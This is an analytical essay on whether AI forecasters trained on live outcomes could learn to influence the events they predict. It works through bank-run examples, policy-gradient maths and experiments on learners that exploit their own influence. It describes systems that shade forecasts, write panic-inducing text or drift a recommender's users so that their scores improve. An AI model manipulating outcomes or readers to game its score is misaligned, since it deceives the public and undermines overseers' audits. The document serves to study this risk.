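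With a slope of 0.01, the score-optimal forecast is 29.8 percent, and the push on a forecast of 30 percent is the same as an error of 0.2 points would produce. The learning rate would have to be about 0.000001 for the random deviation to be as small as this distortion, and moving halfway to the optimum would then take about 350,000 forecasts.

The signal also fades as the forecast improves. When the calm newspaper reaches 28 percent, the remaining push is 0.008, and it takes more than 250,000 forecasts for it to equal one standard error. McCandlish and colleagues found that their version of this ratio, the *gradient noise scale*, rises as the loss falls during training. Han and Yang found the same pattern in their control problems, where noisy updates often failed to converge. A real forecaster may therefore approach the score-optimal forecast without settling on it.

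### Training also reduces the variation

Varied forecasts raise the average loss. For the calm newspaper, a spread of 5 points adds 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.0020, which is four times the reduction available from moving the forecast from 30 to 27.5 percent. Training therefore pushes harder toward uniform answers than toward exploiting the readers' reactions.

Language models often lose variety during reinforcement learning. Developers measure this variety by *entropy*, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when it favors a few. In one run of a search agent described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models whose entropy collapsed more severely were also more poorly calibrated. Raising the sampling temperature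 makes unlikely words more common, but according to research cited in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), this delays the collapse without preventing it.

These measurements cover all the text a model produces, so they don't show how much the spread of a forecast would shrink. If that spread fell from 5 points to 1, detecting the same influence would take 25 times as many outcomes. But for a bell-curve policy, the expected push would still be 0.04 at any spread above zero.

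### When percentages are tokens

A language model writes its forecast in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and "30" may be a single token. Training changes the model's forecasts by making some tokens more likely and others less likely, not by sliding a number smoothly from 30 to 29 percent.

This still doesn't require a leap if the model already gives several answers some probability. Suppose the calm newspaper's system sometimes prints "25" and sometimes "30". As calculated earlier, both forecasts have an expected loss of 0.2100. If readers ignored the newspaper and runs happened 30 percent of the time, "30" would be better by 0.0025. The influence removes that advantage, which is the usual reason to prefer the honest answer.

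If the system also prints "28" occasionally, that answer has an expected loss of 0.2095, which is lower than the loss for either of the other two answers. Training would therefore make "28" more likely on average, even if the model did not represent 28 as lying between 25 and 30. Without the readers' reaction, the expected loss for "28" would be 0.0004 higher than for "30".

The strength of the push depends on how often the system already gives each answer. If it prints "28" with probability π and "30" otherwise, the push on the balance between them is proportional to

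π(1 − π) × 0.0005

An answer the system gives 1 percent of the time produces a push about 25 times weaker than one it gives half the time, and an answer it never gives produces no push. The answers 28 and 30 are so close that each would need about 320,000 trials before the difference in their average losses equaled one standard error.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, showed that a policy gradient can learn to give good probabilities when each probability is a separate token. Their minimal model had 99 tokens, one for each percentage from 1 to 99, and no built-in information that neighboring tokens had similar meanings. They trained it on 10,000 artificial yes-or-no questions, each with one randomly drawn answer. For three of the four methods they tested, the average gap between forecast and frequency was at most half a percentage point.

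They also trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters, to predict the results of gene experiments. The same three methods reduced its calibration error on new experiments to about 4 points. An error that large could hide the 2.25-point gap that the influence in the newspaper example would create.

### Pooling weak signals across questions

Nobody will collect 8,400 outcomes for one bank, but a language model uses the same parameters for many questions. If 1,000 banks all had depositors with a slope of 0.1, and the model learned to lower its low forecasts slightly for all of them, about nine forecasts per bank would give the same total signal.

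Signals pooled in this way across the artificial questions that Bereket and Leskovec used. The questions in each of 20 categories shared one set of parameters, so the model learned each category's frequency from about 500 separate answers. The model's output could not change those answers, so the experiment shows that weak signals about accuracy can pool across questions, but only suggests that signals about influence would do the same.

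The questions have to push a shared habit in the same direction. With a positive slope, a forecast of 30 percent improves by moving down and a forecast of 70 percent by moving up. In an equal mix of the two, a habit of lowering every forecast would bring no net improvement, but a habit of moving forecasts away from 50 percent would improve both.

The pushes from self-fulfilling and self-defeating events can cancel out. If a public warning reduces the danger, so that p(q) = 0.33 − 0.1q, the influence pushes a 30 percent forecast up toward 31.7. If half the questions were of this kind and half were bank questions, a system that treated them all alike would receive no push on average. If 70 percent were self-fulfilling, the push would be 0.016 instead of 0.04, and it would take about 52,500 forecasts for the push to equal one standard error. The shared forecast would settle at about 29.1 percent.

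But a language model can read the question, and if it can tell a bank run from an epidemic that people will try to prevent, it could learn to forecast slightly low for the bank run and slightly high for the epidemic. It would then need about 8,400 separate outcomes to learn each habit. Cancellation probably offers less protection as models improve, since better models should more easily tell the two kinds of question apart.

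Questions whose outcomes the forecast can't influence also weaken the signal. If only one question in 100 had a slope of 0.1, and the system couldn't tell which, it would need about 84 million forecasts in total, and its shared forecast would settle only 0.02 points below the honest one. If it could tell which questions mattered, 840,000 forecasts would be enough, because 8,400 of them would be about events it could influence.

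Pooled signals can also come from faults in training. Standard GRPO made forecasts too extreme in experiments by Bereket and Leskovec, as it had for Turtel and colleagues. Self-fulfilling influence also makes forecasts more extreme. To tell the two causes apart, a developer would have to train a second forecaster the same way without publishing its forecasts.

### A penalty for departing from the starting model

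Developers often add a penalty that grows as the trained policy moves away from the model it started as. They usually measure the difference by *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For two bell curves with the same spread, it equals the squared distance between their averages divided by twice the squared spread. With a spread of 5 points and a starting average of 30 percent, the calm newspaper's training minimizes, apart from a constant,

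0.8 × (average − 0.275)² + λ × 200 × (average − 0.30)²

where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.001, the forecast settles at 28 percent. With λ = 0.01, it settles at 29.3, and with λ = 0.1, at 29.9. Because the newspaper has so little to gain from the distortion, even a weak penalty can prevent most of it. A smaller spread makes the same penalty more restrictive. With a spread of 1 point and λ = 0.001, the forecast settles at about 29.7 percent.

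The penalty protects honesty only if the starting forecast was honest. If the model started at 20 percent, the penalty would pull the forecast below 27.5 percent instead of toward 30. According to research that *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* cites, the penalty can also help preserve variation in the answers, which would make the influence easier to detect. The paper itself leaves the penalty out because recent work on reasoning tasks found that its effect was often negligible or counterproductive. A developer who left it out when training on live forecasts would remove a restraint on small distortions.

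### When all the likely answers score about the same

A policy gradient is also weak when a model's likely answers all earn similar rewards. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a limit on its size for each input:

gradient size ≤ 6 × L × γ × s^(2/3)

Here L is the length of the output in tokens, γ measures how strongly the model's parameters affect its scores for possible next tokens, and s is the standard deviation of the reward across outputs. When s is close to zero, the gradient must be too, even if a much better answer exists. They proved a similar result for *Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method.

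For live forecasts, the relevant s is the variation between answers in expected reward, averaged over outcomes. It is about 0.0035 with the calm newspaper's spread of 5 points, and about 0.0004 with a spread of 1 point. The recorded rewards vary much more, with a standard deviation of about 0.18, because a run either happens or doesn't. A developer who saw this wide variation might wrongly conclude that the model had plenty to learn from.

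The effect is common in language-model training. Razin and colleagues found that three of seven text-generation datasets contained many inputs whose rewards varied little and were poor on average. Reinforcement learning improved these inputs much less than others. Developers usually train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each update, but this didn't solve the problem because inputs with larger gradients dominated the batch. If a forecaster also trained on tasks where good and bad answers earned very different rewards, those tasks could outweigh the influenced questions in the same way.

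In a controlled test, Razin and colleagues first taught small models to spread their probability over several labels for each example, then rewarded only one label. For some examples, the models had learned not to give the rewarded label. The researchers calculated the exact average gradient, which eliminated sampling noise. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach high rewards on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised learning quickly succeeded.

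Those examples resemble all-or-nothing influence more than gradual influence, because the models almost never gave the rewarded answer. A newspaper that prints 30 percent already prints 27 and 28 fairly often, and its gradient is small mainly because those answers score only slightly better than 30. The theorem applies in both cases, but the test probably exaggerates how hard the gradual case would be. Raising the sampling temperature also did not help in the text-generation tests, which the researchers attributed partly to the huge number of possible outputs. A higher temperature might work better for a forecaster choosing among only 101 percentages.

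Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, extended the theory from the size of one gradient to training time. They proved that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power of −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller raises the minimum time tenfold. They also proved that one model can learn quickly and another slowly from the same reward, depending on which answers each already tends to give. Two newspapers with the same readers and the same scoring rule could therefore learn to exploit their influence at very different speeds.

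Researchers have also counted how often training gets no signal because every sampled answer earns the same reward. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that all eight answers tied in 58.77 percent of training steps in a GRPO run on mathematics problems, with the share rising from 53.6 percent early in training to 61.8 percent late. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that the share peaked at 85 percent in its own experiments. In both cases, answers were marked right or wrong, so ties were much more common than they would be among varied forecasts.

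Ties become likely when a forecaster gives one percentage most of the time. Suppose the newspaper's system outputs only a number, samples four answers at a time, and outputs "30" with probability 0.9. All four answers will then be "30" in about 66 percent of groups. If each answer had its own outcome, the rewards could still differ, because some banks would suffer runs and others wouldn't. But all the rewards would be for the same answer, so the updates would cancel exactly once training subtracted the group's average. The system could learn how its forecasts affect readers only from the other 34 percent of groups.

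## What if influence needs a rare, specific action?

The exploration gate is the claim that a learner can't acquire a kind of influence it never tries. It applies most clearly when influence depends on one rare action. Whether an action is rare depends on the sampling spread as well as on how readers react. A learner can easily learn about a threshold two spreads away from its usual forecast, but it will almost never reach one six spreads away during training.

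### Waiting for the first trial

Language models choose among outputs with a *softmax*. The model gives every option a number, called a *logit*, and the softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities. Raising an option's logit makes it more likely. For a single choice of this kind, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the gradient as

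gradient on an action's logit = its probability × its advantage

The *advantage* of an action is its expected reward minus the policy's average reward. Suppose the alarming sentence from the start of the report has a probability of one in a million and an advantage of 0.5. The expected gradient on the sentence's logit is then 0.0000005. An advantage of 0.5 is generous, because an honest forecaster's expected Brier loss is never above 0.25, so no trick could improve its reward by more than 0.25.

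Individual updates differ from this average. In almost every episode, the system writes something else, and the sentence's logit moves by about a millionth of that output's advantage. Once in a million episodes, on average, the system writes the sentence, and its logit rises by about 0.5. Until that happens, the sampled data contain no information about the sentence's reward.

The first trial takes a million episodes on average, but there is an even chance that it comes within about 693,000 and a 37 percent chance that a million pass without one. A live system that collected about 320 graded outcomes a day, as in the earlier example, would take 8.6 years on average to reach its first trial.

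The sentence also needs more than one success to become common. Suppose each gradient estimate changes the logit by its full value, and the rest of the policy's probability is spread thinly over many other outputs. The first trial then multiplies the sentence's probability by about 1.65, so the next wait averages about 600,000 episodes, the one after that about 370,000, and so on. Altogether the sentence takes about 2.5 million episodes to become common. With a learning rate a tenth as large, it takes about 20 million.

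The calm newspaper could gain only 0.0005 by shading its forecast, a thousandth of the payoff in this example. But the effect of its influence reached one standard error after about 8,400 forecasts, long before the system here would be likely to try its sentence even once.

In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) prove that the link between rarity and training time is hard to avoid. They study a simplified language model with one correct response to each prompt, which earns a reward of 1, while any other response earns 0. If the model starts out giving the correct response with probability α, training needs a number of graded answers that grows in proportion to 1/α. Under their assumptions, no other learner using the same model and rewards can do much better in the worst case. In their experiment with a small model, correct responses that started with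 a probability near zero stayed near zero on average.

*Small steps no more* (2025) proves that a basic stochastic policy gradient ends up favoring the best action whatever its learning rate, but this can still take a very long time. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), a survey, explains that the softmax method is unreasonably slow while the best action's probability is close to zero. The survey also describes a penalty that fixes this by keeping every action's probability from getting too close to zero. Developers use such penalties to find better answers, but in live forecasting the same penalty would also make the system try the alarming sentence more often.

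### A threshold two spreads away, or six

A forecaster may still be able to learn to use a threshold in its readers' reactions, such as a ministry's fixed cutoff. Suppose depositors ignore any forecast of a bank run below 30 percent, and no run happens. At 30 percent or more, they get nervous, and the chance of a run is 50 percent. The expected Brier loss is 0.09 just below the cutoff and 0.29 just above it, a difference of 0.2.

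If the system's forecasts follow a bell curve, some of them may land on the other side of the cutoff, and the average score then changes smoothly as the center of the curve moves. Write d for the distance from the average forecast to the threshold, σ for the sampling spread, and φ for the height of the standard bell curve. The jump contributes

gradient from the jump = size of jump × φ(d/σ) / σ

With a jump of 0.2 and a spread of 5 points, this gives the following values.

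| Average forecast | Distance from the 30 percent threshold | Share of forecasts below it | Gradient from the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 spreads | 1 in 44 | 0.22 |
| 45% | 3 spreads | 1 in 740 | 0.018 |
| 50% | 4 spreads | 1 in 32,000 | 0.0005 |
| 60% | 6 spreads | 1 in a billion | 0.00000002 |

The calm newspaper's entire influence term was 0.04. At two spreads, a hard threshold pushes on the forecast five times as strongly as that gradual influence did, but at six spreads it has no practical effect.

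The accuracy term also matters here, because it pulls nearby forecasts toward the honest, self-consistent forecast of 50 percent. At 40 percent the jump has a slightly stronger effect than the accuracy term, so training on average carries the forecast down through the threshold. The two effects balance at about 40.6 percent, and by 45 percent the accuracy term is much stronger. A forecaster that starts at 50 percent therefore settles at about 49.97 percent, with an expected loss of about 0.25, even though a forecast of zero would be perfectly accurate and have no loss.

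If the spread doubles to 10 points and the depositors stay the same, the threshold is only two spreads from 50 percent, and the total push toward it is about 0.13. Nothing on the way down is strong enough to stop the forecast, so training carries it past 30 percent and on toward zero. Whether influence is marginal or all-or-nothing for a given learner therefore depends on both the shape of p(q) and the distance to the threshold, measured in sampling spreads.

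*Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2024) develops the general theory of this blurring. It shows that a bell-curve policy blurs the score that the learner works from in the same way that heat spreads through a material, so sharp features fade first. Too little spread leaves the score jagged, while too much can erase a narrow peak. In a simulated task where a one-legged robot learns to stand, training was stable with spreads of 0.05 and 0.5 but not with 0.005 or 5. In another simulation, a drone learning to balance started with the best possible policy, but its performance collapsed after one round of training and never recovered. The best policy sat on a peak so narrow that the noise in the drone's own actions hid it.

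Influence that needs an exact number would have the same problem. Suppose readers react only to a forecast of 37 percent, and this reaction is worth 0.2. With a spread of 5 points, at most about 8 percent of forecasts round to 37, so the average benefit can't exceed about 0.016. Such influence is hard to keep as well as hard to find, unless the system can put most of its probability on that one number, as a language model can.

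Wang and colleagues also prove that, for a bell-curve policy whose spread can change, no setting with a positive spread is a strict local maximum of the average score. So if training settles at such a maximum, the spread must have shrunk to zero, which fits the earlier finding that training reduces variation. In the depositor example, a forecaster sitting near 50 percent would improve its score by varying its answers less. Once its spread had fallen from 5 points to 2, the threshold would be ten spreads away instead of four.

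Some developers build training methods to handle jumps in the score. In *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, Na and Lee (2026) adapt a method that needs the score to vary smoothly with the action. They smooth the score mathematically so that the method still works when the score jumps. On control tasks whose rewards they had divided into steps, their version beat the standard one in most cases. A developer might adopt a method like this for ordinary reasons and, in live training, also make it easier for the forecaster to learn thresholds in the readers' reactions.

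### Settling too early on the honest answer

A learner may start with a reasonable chance of trying the influential action, then lose that chance as training goes on. Mei, Xiao and colleagues illustrate this with three actions that have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. For a forecaster, these could be a manipulative answer, an honest one and a careless one. The policy starts out choosing the careless answer 94 percent of the time. If it starts with a 5 percent chance of choosing the best action and 1 percent for the second best, it gets close to the best action within 100 steps. If those two percentages are swapped, it takes more than 7,000 steps to escape from the second best.

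Both better actions beat the average at first. The one that starts more common grows faster and gains most of the probability that the careless action loses. By then the policy's average reward is close to 0.9, so the best action grows slowly, because its advantage is only 0.1 and is multiplied by its small probability. In live forecasting, ordinary progress in accuracy could delay a forecaster's discovery of manipulation in the same way. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) prove in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* that this kind of policy is unavoidably sensitive to its starting point, and they propose a different formula for turning numbers into probabilities.

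The three-action example uses exact gradients, as if training could average over infinitely many samples. With real samples, a policy can become permanently stuck on one action. In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) measure this risk with a *committal rate*, which is how fast the chance of drawing any other action would shrink if the learner kept drawing the same one.

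Suppose the chance of trying another action goes 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The probability of never trying one is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on, which falls to zero, so the learner is certain to try another action eventually. If the chance halves each time, as in 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, the probability of never trying another action is about 29 percent. Ordinary softmax policy gradients behave like the slower sequence. *Natural policy gradients*, which take larger steps for rare actions, behave more like the faster one, so they can settle permanently on a worse action. Researchers often treat PPO, a widely used method, as a relative of natural policy gradients.

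This protection is weak. The proofs assume a single situation and rewards without noise, but a live forecaster's rewards are nearly all noise. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that subtracting a suitable average from the reward can prevent the lock-in, and many developers already subtract some average. A team might also train several copies and keep the best, an approach Mei and colleagues recommend to counter bad luck in training. If each copy had a 29 percent chance of never trying the manipulative answer, the chance that none of ten copies ever tried it would be about 1 in 250,000.

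The most dramatic result about slow learning applies to long sequences of actions. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) describes a chain of situations with at most three actions in each, where learning what to do in one situation depends on what the learner does in others. The method has exact gradients and starts by choosing evenly among the actions, so rarity doesn't cause the slow learning. The learning time for one link of the chain is roughly the time for the link two places earlier raised to the power of 1.5. If one link took 1,000 steps, the links two, four and six places later would take about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion steps.

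The theorem doesn't apply to the newspaper's daily number, because a single forecast isn't a chain. It is more relevant to a plan with many stages, such as building a reputation over months and then timing a warning to make use of that reputation. However, the theorem covers only the plain softmax method. Natural policy gradients don't have this explosion when the gradients are exact, and Li and colleagues offer this as a reason why methods like PPO work better in practice.

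### When a smooth reaction still needs a leap

In the original bank example, small steps couldn't reach the best score even though readers reacted smoothly. To see how large a leap that can require, suppose a different newspaper has readers whose reaction follows an S-curve:

p(q) = 0.2 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(−20(q − 0.5)))

This influence is marginal everywhere, but the expected loss again has two valleys.

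| Published forecast | Chance of a run | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 20% | 0.161 |
| 30% | 21% | 0.175 |
| 40% | 29% | 0.218 |
| 49% | 54% | 0.251 |
| 64% | 91% | 0.156 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.048 |

A newspaper that starts near 20 percent settles at about 19, even though the loss at 95 percent is less than a third as large. To do better than 19, a sampled forecast has to be above about 63 percent. With a spread of 5 points, that is nearly nine spreads away, and the chance of drawing such a forecast is about one in a billion billion. With a spread of 10 points, the chance is about one in 185,000. Draws in between, such as 35 or 45 percent, score worse than usual, so on average they train the newspaper to stay low.

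Tessler, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2019), in *Distributional Policy Optimization*, prove that any policy gradient that draws its actions from a bell curve can get stuck. For any starting policy and any limit on step size, there is a problem on which the method ends up with less than half of the best possible value. In their example, the reward has two peaks and the learner starts on the lower one. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives a very simple case in which the learner could represent the best policy but still gets stuck, because every small change to its current policy makes the result worse.

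Tessler and colleagues attribute the problem to the bell curve. A bell curve can't give high probability to 20 and 95 while giving little to 50, so it has to move through the bad forecasts in between. A language model that picks "20" or "95" as a token can shift probability directly from one to the other, provided it already sometimes outputs "95".

Suppose the second newspaper's system prints "95" once in 1,000 forecasts and otherwise stays near 19. Printing "95" lowers the expected loss by about 0.113, and the loss after each "95" has a standard deviation of about 0.196. The advantage equals one standard error after about three trials, or 3,000 published forecasts, fewer than the 8,400 needed to detect the calm newspaper's gradual influence. A language model can therefore learn a large jump to a specific output more easily than a gradual change, if the jump isn't too rare and lowers the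 loss enough.

### Could small steps lead up to steering?

The exploration gate would protect much less if a learner could reach a rare steering action gradually, through milder versions that it already produces. The most direct argument for this possibility is that the milder versions may earn part of the reward.

Suppose a system writes reports about banks that each have a 30 percent chance of a run, and it independently includes each of three reassuring phrases in 1 percent of reports. If only the full combination calms depositors, the system tries it once in a million reports on average. If each phrase on its own cuts the chance of a run by 10 percentage points, the system can learn about each one separately. A phrase's effect on the score equals one standard error after 21 appearances, which takes about 2,100 reports. As the system uses each phrase more often, the combination also appears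 more often.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu find the same contrast in their theory. Training that grades only complete responses can need as many as k^N graded answers in the worst case, where N is the length of the response and k is the number of options for each token. If each partial response is also checked for whether it is right so far, the number is closer to N × k. For a ten-word phrase with 100 options for each word, these figures are 10^20 and 1,000, ignoring the other terms in the formulas. In their experiment, the intermediate checks raised scores on the prompts that had stayed at zero without them.

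But a newspaper's readers react to the whole report rather than to each word, so the system gets only one outcome. The argument still works for the three phrases because their effects add up, but not for an app that checks for one exact word.

#### Trust and the size of the slope

If a forecaster becomes more accurate, people may trust it and rely on it more, which would increase the influence slope. The incentive to shade forecasts would then grow even if the forecaster had done nothing to seek more influence. This conjecture seems plausible, but the arithmetic is not as simple as this. The table below keeps the honest forecast at 30 percent and changes only the slope.

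| Influence slope | Best-scoring forecast | True chance | Gap | Gain over honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27.5% | 29.75% | 2.25 points | 0.0005 |
| 0.3 | 15% | 25.5% | 10.5 points | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 15% | 15 points | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0% | 3% | 3 points | 0.18 |

Tripling the slope from 0.1 to 0.3 makes the gain 18 times as large, but it also makes the distortion much easier to detect. An auditor would need about 1,650 forecasts to detect the gap at a slope of 0.1, but only about 69 at 0.3. At a slope of 0.5, the forecaster would call a run impossible at some banks, and about one in seven of them would have one. Readers who noticed would stop trusting the forecaster, and the slope would fall again.

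So the loop from accuracy to trust to influence probably limits itself at moderate slopes if someone tracks the forecaster's accuracy, but it may not at very high ones. At a slope of 0.9, the forecaster is wrong by only 3 points because events follow its forecasts closely, so its record would give readers little reason to stop using it. How a forecaster would get from 0.3 to 0.9 without losing its readers is unclear, although it might happen if trust grew faster than the forecaster learned to exploit it.

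Ordinary training also doesn't reward the system for earning trust. If the reward for today's forecast depends only on today's outcome, a forecast that makes readers more responsive next month gets no extra reward. Trust can grow as a side effect of accuracy, but training wouldn't reinforce a plan to build it. A developer could change that by rewarding the system for its total score over many months. The system would then have to work out which of its many past forecasts had earned the trust. Delayed rewards of this kind are part of why the chain that Li and colleagues built is so slow to learn.

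#### When halfway versions cost score

A forecaster may not be able to learn influence gradually, because many tricks for influencing an outcome need several changes at once. In the earlier bank example, the chance of a run depends only on the report's wording, and rises from 20 to 95 percent if the report contains the alarming sentence.

| | Ordinary wording | With the alarming sentence |
|---|---|---|
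| Forecast of 20% | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| Forecast of 95% | 0.72 | 0.05 |

The numbers in the table are expected losses. Causing a panic and predicting it scores better than honesty, but doing only one of the two scores far worse, so with this pair of forecasts there is no gradual path from honesty to the better score. If the system usually prints 20 percent, then nearly every time it tries the sentence, a run follows that it said was unlikely. Training will make the sentence rarer, which makes the better-scoring combination harder to find.

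A capable language model might avoid this problem because it doesn't choose the sentence and the number independently. After writing that a bank is about to collapse, it will probably give a high probability. In this example, writing the sentence improves the model's score on average if the model follows it with 95 percent at least 80 percent of the time and with 20 percent otherwise. The protection therefore depends on the model being somewhat incoherent, and better models are usually more coherent. The model still has to write the sentence before training can act on it, but training would then reinforce the sentence instead of suppressing it.

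#### From a habit to a strategy

A forecaster that learned to shade its numbers wouldn't necessarily have learned to influence people in general. Suppose the calm newspaper's system has learned to print 27.5 percent instead of 30 for bank runs, and then does the same for an epidemic that public warnings help to prevent, with p(q) = 0.33 − 0.1q. Its expected loss there is 0.2118, compared with 0.2100 for an honest forecast of 30 percent. That increase is more than three times the reduction it achieved on bank runs. Learning to lower its numbers also wouldn't teach the system which sentences frighten depositors or when to publish.

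Training on a wide variety of live questions might favor a general rule over separate habits. If there were 100 kinds of question, each with its own direction of influence at a slope of 0.1, learning a separate habit for each would take about 8,400 outcomes, or 840,000 in total. A single rule, "work out how readers will react and shift toward the more certain outcome", would improve the score on all of them, so every question would provide evidence for it. A system that already understood people well enough to follow the rule could in principle learn it much sooner than the separate habits. But gradients reinforce what the system already does some of the time, and a system that has only ever tried to be accurate may rarely reason about readers. The theorems described here don't settle whether a large language model would learn the rule or the separate habits.

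The difference would show up on an unfamiliar question, such as one that describes a new group of readers who do the opposite of what most depositors do. A system with only the shading habit would lower its forecast as usual and score worse as a result. A system that had learned to reason about its readers would raise its forecast on the first attempt, and could use the same reasoning to choose the words printed beside the forecast.

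## What have experiments with trained systems found?

In experiments, trained systems have learned to exploit both gradual and all-or-nothing influence. They usually discovered it through ordinary variation in their behavior, without needing a rare action. But most of these systems were simple learners in invented worlds or chatbots rated by simulated users, so the results apply only indirectly to a forecaster that publishes probabilities.

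### Influence that pays off a round later

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built two small tests of whether a learner would change its own future data to make its task easier. When a behavior would improve the learner's score, they call the incentive for it *hidden* if the learner wouldn't pick up the behavior even with unlimited training, and *revealed* if it would.

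In the prediction test, a learner predicts two random numbers each round. Both average zero, and the loss is the squared error, so the honest prediction is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. This influence is all-or-nothing, since a prediction of 0.4 has no more effect than a prediction of 0. Always predicting just above 0.5 for the second number adds 0.25 to the expected loss on that number and removes all loss on the first.

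In the cooperation test, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous choice. Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by half a point and raises the next round's by a full point. Always cooperating earns 0 points per round, while always defecting earns −0.5. Training counts only the current round's reward, so the learner is supposed to defect.

Ordinary training passed both tests. Supervised learning kept its predictions near zero, and REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient, learned to defect. In both tests, the influence helps only in the next round, which training didn't count. But a newspaper's forecast of a bank run changes the outcome that decides its own score, so these results don't show that a policy gradient would ignore that influence. Lack of exploration can't explain why REINFORCE defected, because about two thirds of its starting policies tried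 both actions often, defecting between 27 and 73 percent of the time.

The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added *population-based training*. This method trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate.

| Training method | Exploited the influence? | With context swapping |
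|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning or REINFORCE alone | Almost never | No remedy needed |
| Population-based training | Often, with large populations and short intervals | Rarely, though 10 learners with selection every round still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time |
| A second REINFORCE loop around the first | Yes, if it added up rewards from more than one round | Much less |
| Q-learning from a special starting point | In 10 of 30 runs | Never |

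An example with five learners shows how selection can favor cooperation even when it uses only one round's reward at a time. If all five cooperate, each earns 0. If one switches to defecting, it earns 0.5 in that round, and selection copies it. But repeated defection earns −0.5, which is less than cooperators earn, so within a few rounds selection replaces the defectors with cooperators. A learner that cooperates now has usually cooperated before, and selection favors it because of that earlier choice.

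Something similar could happen to the newspaper if depositors reacted to a whole month of forecasts. A developer who compared two versions of the system after a month would measure most of the reaction that daily grading misses.

Q-learning failed for a related reason. It estimates each action's value by averaging the rewards the action has earned. Defecting right after cooperating earns 0.5, which raises the estimate for defecting. If the learner then keeps defecting, it earns −0.5 per round, the estimate falls, and the learner goes back to cooperating. Some runs stayed in this pattern for 50,000 rounds. However, the learner always learned to defect unless Krueger and colleagues started it with a synthetic memory of a bad result from defecting and with cooperation as its previous choice.

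The prediction test has a threshold of 0.5, and training noise could have carried the learners past it. Suppose each update uses one outcome and the full squared error. With a learning rate of 0.01, the second prediction varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so 0.5 is five standard deviations away. With a rate of 0.1, the standard deviation is about 0.33, and the prediction is above 0.5 about 7 percent of the time. Krueger and colleagues report starting rates between 0.01 and 1, so a large population would include learners that crossed the threshold often, and selection could then copy them. Crossing the threshold was therefore probably not rare in the population, though a learner with a low rate might never have done so.

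*Context swapping*, the remedy in the table, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round. A learner that cooperates then leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next, so selection no longer favors cooperation. This removes the incentive to invest in future rounds but not the newspaper's incentive, because a forecaster that moved to a new city every day would still be scored on an outcome that its own forecast had affected.

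### A recommender that changes its audience

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news site where influence was gradual. The site had ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrived, the system put one type of article at the top of the page, and the user clicked on something. Seeing a type of article at the top slightly increased that user type's interest in it. Users also became more likely to return if the top article interested them, and less likely if it didn't.

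Krueger and colleagues used supervised learning to train small neural networks to predict clicks. They ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, using matching random seeds. Each trial had 20 learners, and population-based training favored the most accurate ones every ten steps.

With selection, accuracy rose faster, but users also changed faster. Their interests drifted further overall, and the audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Recommendations changed users by design in the simulation, so some drift would have happened without selection. The evidence for exploitation is the extra drift that selection caused.

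The extra drift appeared only among learners with more than 60 percent accuracy. Below that level, learners under selection changed their users less than the others did. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners can pick up the incentive. But the drift could also have raised accuracy, since an audience with one type of user is easier for any learner to predict.

The system sampled its recommendations, so different learners changed their audiences in slightly different ways. Selection then kept the learners whose audiences had become easier to predict, so no learner needed to take a rare action. Context swapping didn't help. Krueger and colleagues think it was unsuitable because the copies of the site diverged, so a good prediction in one could be a poor one in another.

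### Predictors that advise a decision-maker

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) studied systems that predict what would happen under each of several possible actions. In an example from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm, a decision-maker wants a certain outcome, which has a 50 percent chance under one action and a 25 percent chance under the other. If the predictor reports both chances honestly, the decision-maker takes the first action, and the predictor's expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If the predictor falsely reports 20 percent for the first action, the decision-maker takes the second, and the expected score improves to −0.56. The false report isn't penalized because nobody takes the first action, so nobody can check the prediction for it.

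In this example, the report for the first action changes the decision only if it falls below 25 percent, so reports of 30 and 50 percent have the same effect. A predictor whose reports varied around 50 percent with a standard deviation of 5 points would report a number below 25 about once in 3.5 million reports. If the second action's chance were 48 percent instead, a report a little more than two points too low would change the decision, but the score would improve by only 0.0008. A predictor that faced many decisions with different gaps between the actions could therefore start with small, easy manipulations, even though each decision has a threshold.

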